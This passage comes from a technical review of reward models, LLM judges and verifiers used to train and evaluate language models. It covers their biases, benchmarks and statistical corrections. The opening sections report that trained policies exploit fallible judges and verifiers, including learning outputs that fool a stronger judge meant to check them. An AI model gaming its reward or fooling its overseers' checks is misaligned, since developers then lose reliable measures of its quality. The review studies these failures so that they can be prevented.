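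Developers can periodically pause training, collect comparisons of the policy's latest responses and train a new reward model on them. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, splitting training into k equal rounds adds βd log k to the true score. With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, four rounds would raise it from 3.1 to 7.3. This estimate is probably optimistic, because it assumes that every new reward model is equally good and that the distances from each round add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test the prediction. Each round of labels also costs money, and new labels can't correct feedback that rewards the wrong thing.

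A hybrid verifier passes answers that its rules reject to a model, and that model can still be exploited, as Huang and colleagues' trained verifier was. For example, the rules reject an empty output, but it still earns the reward if the model wrongly accepts it. A model that gives its verdict directly, such as xVerify, seems the better choice for this role, although the evidence comes from one training run on maths.

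A developer can also restrict when a fallible evaluator influences training. Agrawal and colleagues used a process reward model only when every response to a problem had failed the ordinary check. When the process reward model supplied the main reward instead, accuracy on grade-school maths fell from 71% to 31%. The restriction avoided this collapse, but it can't correct errors in the ordinary check.

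Li and colleagues retrained judges on the outputs that had fooled them, which prevented all eight collapses seen in earlier runs. A new search still found outputs that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. For rubric rewards, a more accurate judge solves only part of the problem. In a study by Mahmoud and colleagues, a strong judge avoided the growing errors that a weak judge made when applying medical rubrics. Yet judges without access to the rubrics preferred the untrained model's responses on 78% of prompts, because the policy had learned to meet written criteria that left out much of what made a response good.

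**Independent checks.** Comparing the training reward with a stronger evaluator's verdicts, as Huang and colleagues did with GPT-4o, can reveal reward hacking before a developer releases the model. Using a trusted verifier for some training steps can also limit the damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using the verifier every tenth step turned plateaus into delays. Preventing collapse required using it every second step, and even then the policy still produced the trigger. These checks depend on an evaluator that the policy can't fool. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which policies trained with reasoning judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge meant to check them. Those policies won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

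## Which errors does each kind make when nothing is trained against it?

Evaluators make systematic errors even when no policy is learning to exploit them, and their inputs explain most of these errors. An evaluator that scores one response alone has nothing to keep its scale fixed, so its scores can shift with features unrelated to quality, such as language. If it reads two responses, its judgment may depend on their order or on a contrast between them. A reference-based judge repeats the mistakes and gaps in its reference. Any evaluator built on a language model may favour text that resembles its own output.

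### Single scores that shift with the language

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested whether four reward models and four LLM judges give the same content the same score in 23 languages. The responses came from RewardBench and professional translations of it into 22 other languages, and each evaluator scored them one at a time.

On a scale from 1 to 5, the LLM judges' average scores differed by up to about 0.5 between languages. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Reward models gave higher scores to texts in languages that are rarer on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81), although language models usually work less well in those languages. The English texts were originals and the others were translations, but that can't explain the differences among the translated languages.

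The evaluators still ranked pairs of responses in the same language well, with accuracy that was often above 90% and varied little between languages. But when the team set one pass mark for all languages, at the median score, the shift made the share of responses that passed differ between languages by up to about 43 percentage points. On safety prompts, one of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward models passed 23% of English responses and 67% of Ukrainian ones, although it ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. One poor response scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

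Adding the same amount to both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged, so the shift cancels in a comparison but stays in the average score. Suppose Hindi adds 0.5 to the scores in the primes example:

| Language | Score of A | Score of B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| Hindi | 1.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 2.05 |

The prediction that 67% of people prefer B is the same in both languages, but with a pass mark of 2.0, B passes only in Hindi. The Bradley-Terry loss also depends only on the gap between the two scores, so training on pairs in the same language doesn't penalize the shift in scores between languages. The shift doesn't cancel when the two responses are in different languages.

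Zhou and colleagues connect the higher scores to uncertainty, but uncertainty is at most part of the cause. Languages whose text the underlying models predicted less well tended to score higher, but language still predicted the scores after the team accounted for this. Within a single language, less predictable chat responses usually scored lower.

Correcting each language's scores by a fixed amount removed 60.9% of the gap in pass rates on average. The rest remains partly because the spread of scores also differs between languages. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B showed the same bias, with gaps of 14 to 33 points. Neither judge was among the strongest models by mid-2026, though the paper calls both "frontier" models.

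LLM judges' single scores are also imprecise. Girrbach, Su and colleagues found in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) that scores given without a reference change from run to run, bunch near the top of the scale and often tie. Taking an average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, as TrustJudge does, gave finer and more stable scores.

### When neither response contains a mistake

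Many pairs of responses in standard tests differ in correctness, safety or how well they follow the prompt. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried to remove such differences and leave only differences in writing quality. Its test set, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in genres such as fiction, poetry and advertising. Twenty language models wrote the texts. The team discarded texts with factual errors or serious grammatical mistakes, and annotators graded the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text.

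The test covered scalar reward models, which return only a number, as well as generative reward models and LLM judges that compared the two texts directly. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Family | Models | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest result in one language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward models | 4 | 52.7% | 46.8% and 62.6% |
| Generative reward models | 3 | 64.6% | 50.3% and 81.8% |
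| LLM judges | 14 | 53.9% | 42.0% and 68.7% |

The paper's summary gives 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models, but only the best of the three reached it, and only in English. The 64.6% in the table is the average for all three models in both languages. By that average, generative models lead scalar models by about 12 points, not the 29 the paper reports.

Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models have mostly learned to detect errors rather than recognise good writing. The scalar models' results fit this, since such models can score about 95% on RewardBench's more objective tasks. But one of them, RM-Mistral-7B, chose the better English text 62.6% of the time, too often to be luck over 1,200 pairs, so some reward models evidently learn a little about style.

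Written reasoning alone doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 48.1% in English and 42.0% in Chinese, and the weakest generative reward model scored at chance in Chinese. All three generative models also come from one series, RM-R1, so the best one's training may matter more than the reasoning it writes before choosing.

The test has some flaws. Two scalar models have the same English results in seven of eight genres. This looks like a copying error, though leaving one of them out raises the scalar models' average only to 53.5%. The paper describes the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840. A bias towards long texts would probably have raised accuracy, so it can't easily explain the scalar models' poor results, but it may have helped the best generative model. The paper also emphasizes a score of 18.2% on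 Chinese poetry, but that genre probably contains only 11 pairs, since almost all its scores are multiples of one eleventh.

### Two responses in a different order

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges for order bias in March and April 2026 by showing them each pair of responses in both orders. A judge without order bias should choose the first response 50% of the time across both orders. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.4, GPT-5.4's by 8.3 and Qwen3 8B's by 19.2.

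The team also counted how often 16 of the judges changed their verdict after the swap. The median rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder test whose pairs differ in correctness. They switched off the written reasoning that some of these models normally produce, so the models may behave differently in ordinary use.

A judge's consistency can vary widely between tasks. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 12.7% of MT-Bench pairs and 38.0% of JudgeBench pairs. It contradicted itself on 78.7% of pairs in a set of long texts in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026). The newer GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% of pairs in another long-form set. Pairs of similar quality may account for some of this, since *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found order bias mostly in such pairs.

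Indecision alone can't make a judge contradict itself on more than half the pairs when the order of the responses is swapped. If a judge picks a given response with probability p in either order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found disagreement on 55.4% of pairs across four older open models, and on 78.8% for Gemma 2. A judge that ignored the content and picked the first response 88% of the time would contradict itself about as often as Gemma 2.

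The favoured position also varies. The judges in that study chose the first response 77.8% of the time. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on pairs of summaries depended on their order in 908 cases, and in 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second. Repeating a comparison in the same order won't reveal the bias. Qwen3 8B, which had the largest order bias in Norman and colleagues' study, was also the most consistent when it saw the same pairs again.

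The usual correction, grading both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as a tie, doubles the number of judgments and discards the judge's real preference on the tied pairs. Awuni and colleagues got contradictory verdicts on more than half their pairs. TrustJudge's method keeps more of the information. Neither correction removes the judge's bias toward an assertive tone, which is the same in both orders.

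The order of a rubric can also affect the scores a judge gives to single responses. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared scores from a rubric in one fixed order with scores balanced over several orders. Even with the least biased judge, the top-ranked response changed in 21% to 38% of cases. Shuffling the rubric for each grading prevents one order from influencing every score in the same direction.

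### Longer responses

Recent measurements of length bias disagree. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, which suggests that length matters much less than it did in studies from 2023. But the figure is surprisingly low, because longer answers are often better and even an unbiased judge should show some correlation. They also used only one set of grading instructions and warn against generalising from it.

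*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four evaluators and found a length bias in all but Skywork's model. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), LLM judges and people rated how verbose various models were. The judges' ratings correlated much more strongly with text length (0.87) than people's did (0.44). This suggests that judges rely on length more than people do, although the ratings measured verbosity rather than quality.

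AlpacaEval corrects for length with a statistical model that predicts the judge's verdict partly from the difference in length between the two responses. It then estimates the win rate for responses of equal length. In the TrustJudge training experiment, this correction removed more than half of the new method's lead.

A length correction removes an average effect and can't distinguish padding from useful detail. In the primes example, response C is longer than the bare "10" because it lists the primes for the user to check, and the correction might take away some of the credit it deserves. The correction can also miss a bias that differs between tasks. If a judge favours long essays but short factual answers, the two biases could cancel in the average and leave nothing to correct.

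### Text that resembles the judge's own

A judge that gives its own responses high marks may be biased, or its responses may be better. To separate the two, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring self-preference as the difference between how often a judge favours its own wrong answers and how often it favours equally wrong answers from a model of similar ability.

Awuni and colleagues separated bias from quality in another way. They took responses from four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi), had a judge from each family compare every pair, and checked whether each family's responses did better with its own judge than with the other three. All four families' responses did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, and by 6.7 points overall.

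A simpler method compares how a judge treats its own family with how it treats the others. On the same data, this makes Qwen look heavily biased (16 points) and Yi unbiased, because Qwen's responses were the best of the four and Yi's the worst. With the better method, both have a bias of 7.6 points. Accounting for human verdicts on the responses did not reduce the bias.

Familiarity may be part of the reason. On average, the judges gave each token about twice the probability when the text came from their own family. Accounting for this shrank the effect by 61%. The paper doesn't claim that familiarity causes the bias, since some other property could make a text both more predictable and more highly rated.

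Judges can favor their own responses even when the criteria are clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as avoiding commas or passing a unit test. On programming tasks, most judges were more likely to mark a failed criterion as met when the response was their own. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to do so, although it made few errors overall. On simple writing instructions, the bias was statistically clear for only two of the 12 judges. It was stronger when judges compared two responses than when they scored them separately. On HealthBench, where many criteria are subjective, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points.

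Studies differ on whether judges favor their own answers. The eight judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) ranked their own medical answers 1.22 places too high on average, with a range from 0.32 to 2.94. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), an apparent preference disappeared once the analysis accounted for quality and left out two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad. Developers therefore need to measure the bias for their own judge and task.

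The usual correction is to use a judge from a developer that made neither of the models being compared. This avoids a direct family advantage, but the judge may still prefer the model that writes more like it. In Awuni and colleagues' data, judges favoured more predictable text even after the analysis accounted for family. Developers also train models on one another's outputs, which can make models from different companies similar.

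A panel of judges from several families is another option, but in Pombal and colleagues' test with writing instructions, a panel of five reduced self-preference without eliminating it. In Awuni and colleagues' comparisons, panels with one judge from the same family as a candidate gave a different result from a panel balanced across all four families 18.5% of the time.

### Errors that evaluators share

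Evaluators that work in different ways can still make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared Jev, a specialised grader from TypeSafe, with three LLM judges, which were fast, cheaper models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Jev reads a response and a list of criteria and returns a probability for each permitted grade, without writing any text. It was often about as accurate as the LLM judges and cost far less.

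One test used the 12 errors about which Jev was most confident on each of seven sets of graded texts, 84 in all. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong grade. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so, an estimate based on how often each judge gave the same wrong grade to other responses with the same criterion and correct grade. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of the errors. In the same test on a second specialised grader, Perplexity's Decider, the LLM judges repeated 86.5% of its errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

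Some of these errors may be reasonable judgments. Among texts graded by several people, the graders disagreed on 62 of the 72 cases where Jev made a confident error. Human graders may also have followed conventions that the written criteria left out. But the judges also shared errors on cases where the graders were unanimous, and combining the judges' verdicts did not clearly beat the most accurate single judge.

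The accuracy of a majority vote depends on whether the judges' errors are independent. Suppose three judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that all three are right is 0.8³ = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

| Relation between the judges' errors | Majority is right |
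|---|---|
| Independent | 89.6% |
| Correlation of 0.391 | 85.8% |
| Identical | 80.0% |

The middle row assumes that the judges all give the same verdict for a shared reason 39.1% of the time and otherwise vote independently. The correlation comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the source of the earlier estimate that nine judges provide about as much information as two. Kohli calculates the number of effective votes as

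k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ = 0.391, three judges provide 1.7 effective votes and nine provide 2.2. However many judges a developer adds, the total stays below 2.6.

Kohli tested nine judges from seven model families on deciding how two sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other or contradicts it. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Equally accurate judges with independent errors would have reached about 94% as a panel. On a second dataset, the panel scored 77.7% and its best member 84.2%. Weaker judges can outvote a better one even when their errors are independent. If one judge is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, the majority is right only 86.8% of the time.

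A panel of evaluators reduces bias most when its members have different biases, such as each favoring its own model family. But nearly all of Zhou and colleagues' eight evaluators gave unusually high scores to Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, so averaging their scores would leave most of that shift.

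## How are the evaluators themselves tested, and do the tests predict their usefulness?

Researchers test evaluators in two ways. They can show an evaluator pairs of responses where the better one is already known and measure its accuracy, which is how often it picks that one. Or they can add up its verdicts over many prompts, rank whole language models by the totals, and compare the ranking with one based on people's votes. An evaluator can do well on one test and poorly on the other, and neither result reliably predicts how good a model trained with that evaluator will be.

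### Single pairs and whole rankings

Suppose models X and Y both answer 100 prompts, and people prefer X's response on 55 and Y's on 45. Suppose also that two evaluators, K and L, judge the same pairs.

| Evaluator | Picks X when people do | Picks Y when people do | Accuracy | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 30 of 55 | 20 of 45 | 50% | 55% |
| L | 43 of 55 | 45 of 45 | 88% | 43% |

K is no better than a coin toss on single pairs, but 25 of its mistakes favour X and 25 favour Y, so the mistakes cancel out and X's win rate is exactly right. L makes only 12 mistakes, but they all favour Y, so L ranks the models in the wrong order.

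An evaluator can match more individual human votes than another and still rank language models less accurately. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on votes from Chatbot Arena. A dummy evaluator that picks the longer response matched 59.8% of the votes, while a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model matched 56.6%. But when each evaluator's verdicts were used to rank 20 language models, the Skywork model's ranking had a correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking, compared with 0.34 for the dummy's. LMArena suggests that accuracy on individual votes may matter more for training, which depends on choices between single responses, and rank correlation more for comparing models.

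### Four public tests

*RewardBench* (2024) is a collection of prompts in chat, reasoning and safety, each with a chosen and a rejected response. An evaluator gets a pair right if it scores the chosen response higher. The test has become too easy, and *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* describes flaws in its data. In the maths section, the correct and incorrect solutions present their final answers in different formats, so a model can guess which solution is correct from the format. GPT-4 supplied some of the labels in the hard chat section, which favours models trained on GPT-4's judgments. Zhilin Wang thinks only about 95% of the labels are right, in which case a score above that may mean that a model has learned the test's errors.

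RM-Bench makes style a less useful clue to which response is correct. The same model writes both responses, and the rejected one is a copy of the chosen one with a mistake inserted, sometimes by changing a single word. Each response comes in a short version, a long version and a long version with formatting. The hardest comparisons pair a short correct response with a long, well-formatted wrong one. In June 2025, Wang recommended RM-Bench as the best general test.

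JudgeBench uses difficult questions in knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. A strong model answers each question several times, and the test keeps the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. The evaluator must then pick the correct answer from a pair. Reasoning models that solve the question before choosing do best. The test has only 350 pairs, so a score of 64% has a margin of error of about 5 points.

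*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses mostly new prompts from real users and gives the evaluator one good response and three bad ones. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench. Part of this drop comes from the format, because an evaluator that picks the better of two responses 95% of the time would find the best of four only 86% of the time (0.95³) if its errors were independent. A section called Ties has questions with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It checks whether every right answer scores above every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones.

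| Test | Size | Score from guessing | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | About 3,000 pairs | 50% | Over 95% (December 2024) |
| RM-Bench | About 1,330 pairs in three styles | 50% | About 70% (original paper) |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | 50% | 64% among conventional reward models (June 2025) |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,865 prompts | 25% on most sections | 84.1% (paper revised after June 2025) |

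These scores go out of date quickly. The RIGHTDIFF judge from 2026, for instance, scored 76.1 on RM-Bench. One of Skywork's 8-billion-parameter models led RewardBench 2, with 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Wang thinks such instructions are too rare in real use to count for so much. He was also surprised that Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked first in June 2025 while the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked 23rd. Pro is ahead of Flash in the revised paper, so the earlier result probably came from how the test was run.

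A high score on one test often doesn't predict a high score on another. Leading reward models did much worse on VerifyBench and WritingPreferenceBench than on RewardBench. In Gehrmann's tests, the best evaluator of translations varied by language.

A test can also work without human labels. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, measured how often 13 judges contradicted themselves when the order of two responses changed. The judges' ranking by consistency correlated at 0.89 with their ranking on RewardBench 2. A consistent judge can still be wrong, but human labels have limits too, since human graders were inconsistent about a third of the time on difficult pairs.

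### Preference Proxy Evaluations

The most direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people whether the policy improved, but this is too expensive to do for every candidate. Frick and colleagues therefore built a cheaper test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They also ran the direct test on nine reward models to find out which of PPE's measurements predicted its results.

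PPE has two sets of data. The first contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Arena visitors. LMArena's web post labels its table of results from these votes "hard prompts", but the figures, including the combined judge's 68.6%, match the paper's table for all prompts. The second set has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. A language model answered each prompt 32 times, and each test's own checker marked the answers. The team generally dropped prompts where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct.

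For the training experiment, Llama 3.1 8B generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them all. For each reward model, the highest-scoring response to a prompt became the chosen response, and one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected response. The team then trained nine copies of Llama with DPO, one for each reward model. Arena visitors compared the trained models' responses without knowing which model was which, casting 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024.

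| Reward model | Accuracy on votes | Rank correlation for 20 models | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (Llama before training) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
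| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

Each Arena score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so four of the nine reward models, including the largest by far, brought no measurable improvement.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of the final Arena score, with a correlation of 0.71 in the table. The rank correlations in the third column had almost no relation to the score (−0.05). The prediction improved, with a correlation of up to 0.80, when Frick and colleagues looked at each reward model's weaker categories of prompt instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak. Accuracy on the correctness data predicted the Arena score less well, and maths was the most informative of its five subjects.

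RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores among the models the team chose, which were popular and had high RewardBench scores. A test can separate good models from bad ones yet fail to rank the best, and differences near the top may reflect quirks in the labels more than quality. The correlation therefore doesn't show that a low RewardBench score is a good sign.

Nine reward models are too few for firm conclusions. The correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9, and it falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models. Wang notes that researchers associated with Chatbot Arena trained Athene 70B, and that the model's training data may resemble PPE's. The experiment also used a single policy and DPO, so the reward models might rank differently with reinforcement learning.

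### RewardBench 2's training experiments

Malik and colleagues checked RewardBench 2 against two uses of a reward model. For one of them, best-of-n, 113 reward models each picked one of 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard tests. The correlation between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of its picks was 0.87.

For reinforcement learning, the team trained Tulu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with PPO and 17 different reward models. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with RewardBench 2 scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all gave about the same result, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached on the same preference data. This agrees with PPE better than it first appears to, because the best and worst policies in PPE were 44 Arena points apart, so the best would win only about 56% of votes against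 the worst.

In PPO training, a reward model's origin mattered more than its RewardBench 2 score. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different branches of the Llama family, even if the reward model was among the best on the benchmark. Reward models trained on different prompts from those used in PPO also did worse. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of using the finished reward model. They add that training the reward model for two passes through the data, rather than the usual one, sometimes helps.

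In other training experiments, accuracy was also an unreliable guide to how well the policy turned out. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better policy. Responses grew longer when the policy was trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but their length stayed stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. *R-Align* (2026) compared generative reward models on the test HelpSteer3. The accuracy of their verdicts correlated at 0.37 with results after RLHF, while a score based on checks of both their verdicts and their reasons correlated at 0.95.

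### Why an accurate reward model can be a poor teacher

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain part of this mismatch. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the distance between them. They measure this distance by the reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two responses drawn from the policy:

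Var = ½ × average of (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Suppose a policy answers the primes prompt in three ways, equally often. Reward models M and N both give gibberish a score of −1, but the policy never writes gibberish.

| Response | M's score | N's score |
|---|---|---|
| C: correct, lists the primes | 0.53 | 0.9 |
| A: correct, bare "10" | 0.52 | 0.1 |
| B: friendly, counts 9 | 0.51 | 0.5 |

If C is best and B worst, M has the order right and N has A and B the wrong way round. But C is only 0.01 above M's average and 0.4 above N's, so N pushes the policy towards C 40 times as hard. Their argument has four steps:

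1. Policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. If the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score, each update is very small.
2. The updates can't grow quickly either, because low variance also limits how fast they change. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount therefore increases at least in proportion to Var^(−1/3). If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. The result applies to true quality as well as to the reward model's own score.
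3. A developer can squeeze the scores together without changing their order. A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore teach arbitrarily slowly, while a much less accurate one that gives a good response a high enough score teaches fast.
4. The variance depends on which responses the policy writes. A reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all, so no reward model is best for every policy.

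The proofs assume exact gradients and very small training steps. Steps 3 and 4 also use a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible response. Multiplying all the scores by 10 would raise the variance without improving the reward model, so comparing variances makes sense only when the scores are on a common scale.

To test the argument, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true quality of responses. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. A sixth used ArmoRM's scores, moved closer together but kept in the same order.

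| Reward model | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model improved true quality much more slowly than less accurate models did. During the first couple of passes through the data, a trained reward model worked better than ArmoRM, even though ArmoRM's score defined true quality. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. The paper acknowledges that the negative correlation is partly due to including the squeezed model. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain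 best, with a correlation of 0.94.

A reward model with high variance also needs to be accurate. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance had the lowest RewardBench score. Training increased the reward from this model the most, but the policies' true quality didn't rise to match. Longer training with an imperfect reward model can also lead to reward hacking, so the main advantage of high variance is faster training.

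Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This fits Malik and colleagues' results, where accuracy predicted performance well for best-of-n but poorly for PPO. A better test for reinforcement learning would measure a reward model on the policy's own responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes weighting each ranking error by how much it harms training. The weighted measure usually predicted results better than plain accuracy, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

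### Correcting a judge with human labels

If a developer only wants to measure a policy, a judge with known error rates can be good enough. Let q be the share of all answers that pass, and TPR and FPR, as before, the shares of right and wrong answers that do. The true share of right answers is

θ = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

If 42% of answers pass, TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.1, the true share is (0.42 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 40%.

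The developer can estimate the error rates from a small sample that people have also graded. Suppose people mark 40 of 100 answers right, and the judge passes 36 of those 40 and 6 of the 60 wrong ones. This gives the rates above, but in a sample this small, TPR could easily be off by 0.05 and FPR by 0.04. Errors of that size could put the estimated share of right answers anywhere from about 35% to 46%. The rates may also differ for a new policy, so people need to grade a sample of its answers too.

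Another correction, prediction-powered inference, takes the judge's average over a large set of answers and subtracts its average error on the human-graded sample. In this example, the judge passed 42 of the 100 answers and people passed 40, so the developer subtracts 2 percentage points.

There is a limit to how much human labelling such corrections can save. With plenty of judge verdicts, the best possible correction makes each human label worth 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. In the example, ρ² is 0.63, so 100 human labels are worth about 270. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier: LLM as Judge Won't Beat Twice the Data* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in the paper's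 experiments were even smaller.

This limit doesn't apply in the example because the judge is right 90% of the time and the policy only 40%. A judge saves the least human labelling on the strongest new models. If a new policy gets 95% of answers right and the judge's error rates stay the same, 100 human labels combined with the judge's labels give an estimate only about as precise as 134 human labels alone.

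*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where the developer knows the error rates only within bounds. Its method looks for the values of θ, TPR and FPR that make all the human and judge labels most probable, while keeping TPR and FPR within ranges calculated from the human-graded sample. For the 100 answers above, the ranges would be roughly 0.82 to 0.94 for TPR and 0.07 to 0.16 for FPR. More human labels narrow the ranges.

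The ranges stop the estimate from drifting to implausible error rates when human labels are scarce. But the estimate is biased if a true rate lies outside its range, which is a real possibility with 75% ranges. On simulated and real data, the method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that use one pair of error rates for all answers. Another version, which estimates separate error rates according to the judge's confidence in its answers, reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest with few human labels.

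## Which evaluator suits which task in language model development?

In general, a reference-based judge suits tasks with a known right answer, a reward model suits scoring many single responses, and a preference model suits deciding which of two responses is better.

| Task | Evaluator to start with | Why it fits | Check it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Rules, then an LLM judge or reward model | There are millions of examples, and few have references | People read samples of what it kept and discarded |
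| Rewarding closed-answer reasoning | Verifier | Each prompt has a known answer | People grade some of the policy's own passes and failures |
| Rewarding open-ended conversation | Reward model or pairwise judge | Many answers are good, and the policy keeps writing new ones | A different evaluator tracks quality during training |
| Picking the best of several responses | Reward model, or tests if they exist | Only the order within one prompt matters | Measure quality separately at several values of n |
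| Comparing two versions of a model | Preference model | The question is already a comparison | Use both orders and report a margin of error |
| Measuring factual accuracy | Reference-based judge | The truth doesn't depend on taste | Experts check the references and the mismatches |
| Judging creative writing | People, with a preference model for early drafts | Quality is a matter of taste | Readers don't know which model wrote which text |
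| Monitoring a deployed system | Reward model or LLM judge | Users' questions come without references | Keep the judge fixed, and have people grade a random sample |

### Filtering data and rewarding checkable answers

A developer filtering training data should first run the checks that need the least compute, so that fewer examples are left for the others. NVIDIA's report *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes programs that discard malformed examples and repetitive text. LLM judges also check the science questions for format, intent and sound reasoning. An internal audit found that some of the models that generated the examples had occasionally added nationalistic phrases such as "our nation", and NVIDIA removed these examples by searching for the wording. A judge that grades only reasoning could easily miss such phrases, so people need to read some of the data that passed.

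The report on a larger NVIDIA model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), describes filters for two kinds of code. The team kept 96,500 database queries after checking them with syntax validators and five LLM judges. For programs that run on graphics chips, the team tested several candidates for each task, discarded the incorrect ones and kept the fastest. Speed can be measured directly, so this step didn't need a model of people's preferences.

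DeepSeek-R1 established the usual approach to closed-answer reasoning in 2025. Its developers rewarded reasoning with rules that checked answers, formats and the results of running code, and used reward models for general helpfulness. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* credits rule-based rewards with "zero latency", which slightly overstates their speed, since running tests takes time. NVIDIA limited Nemotron 3 Nano's programming problems to 50 tests each to reduce that time.

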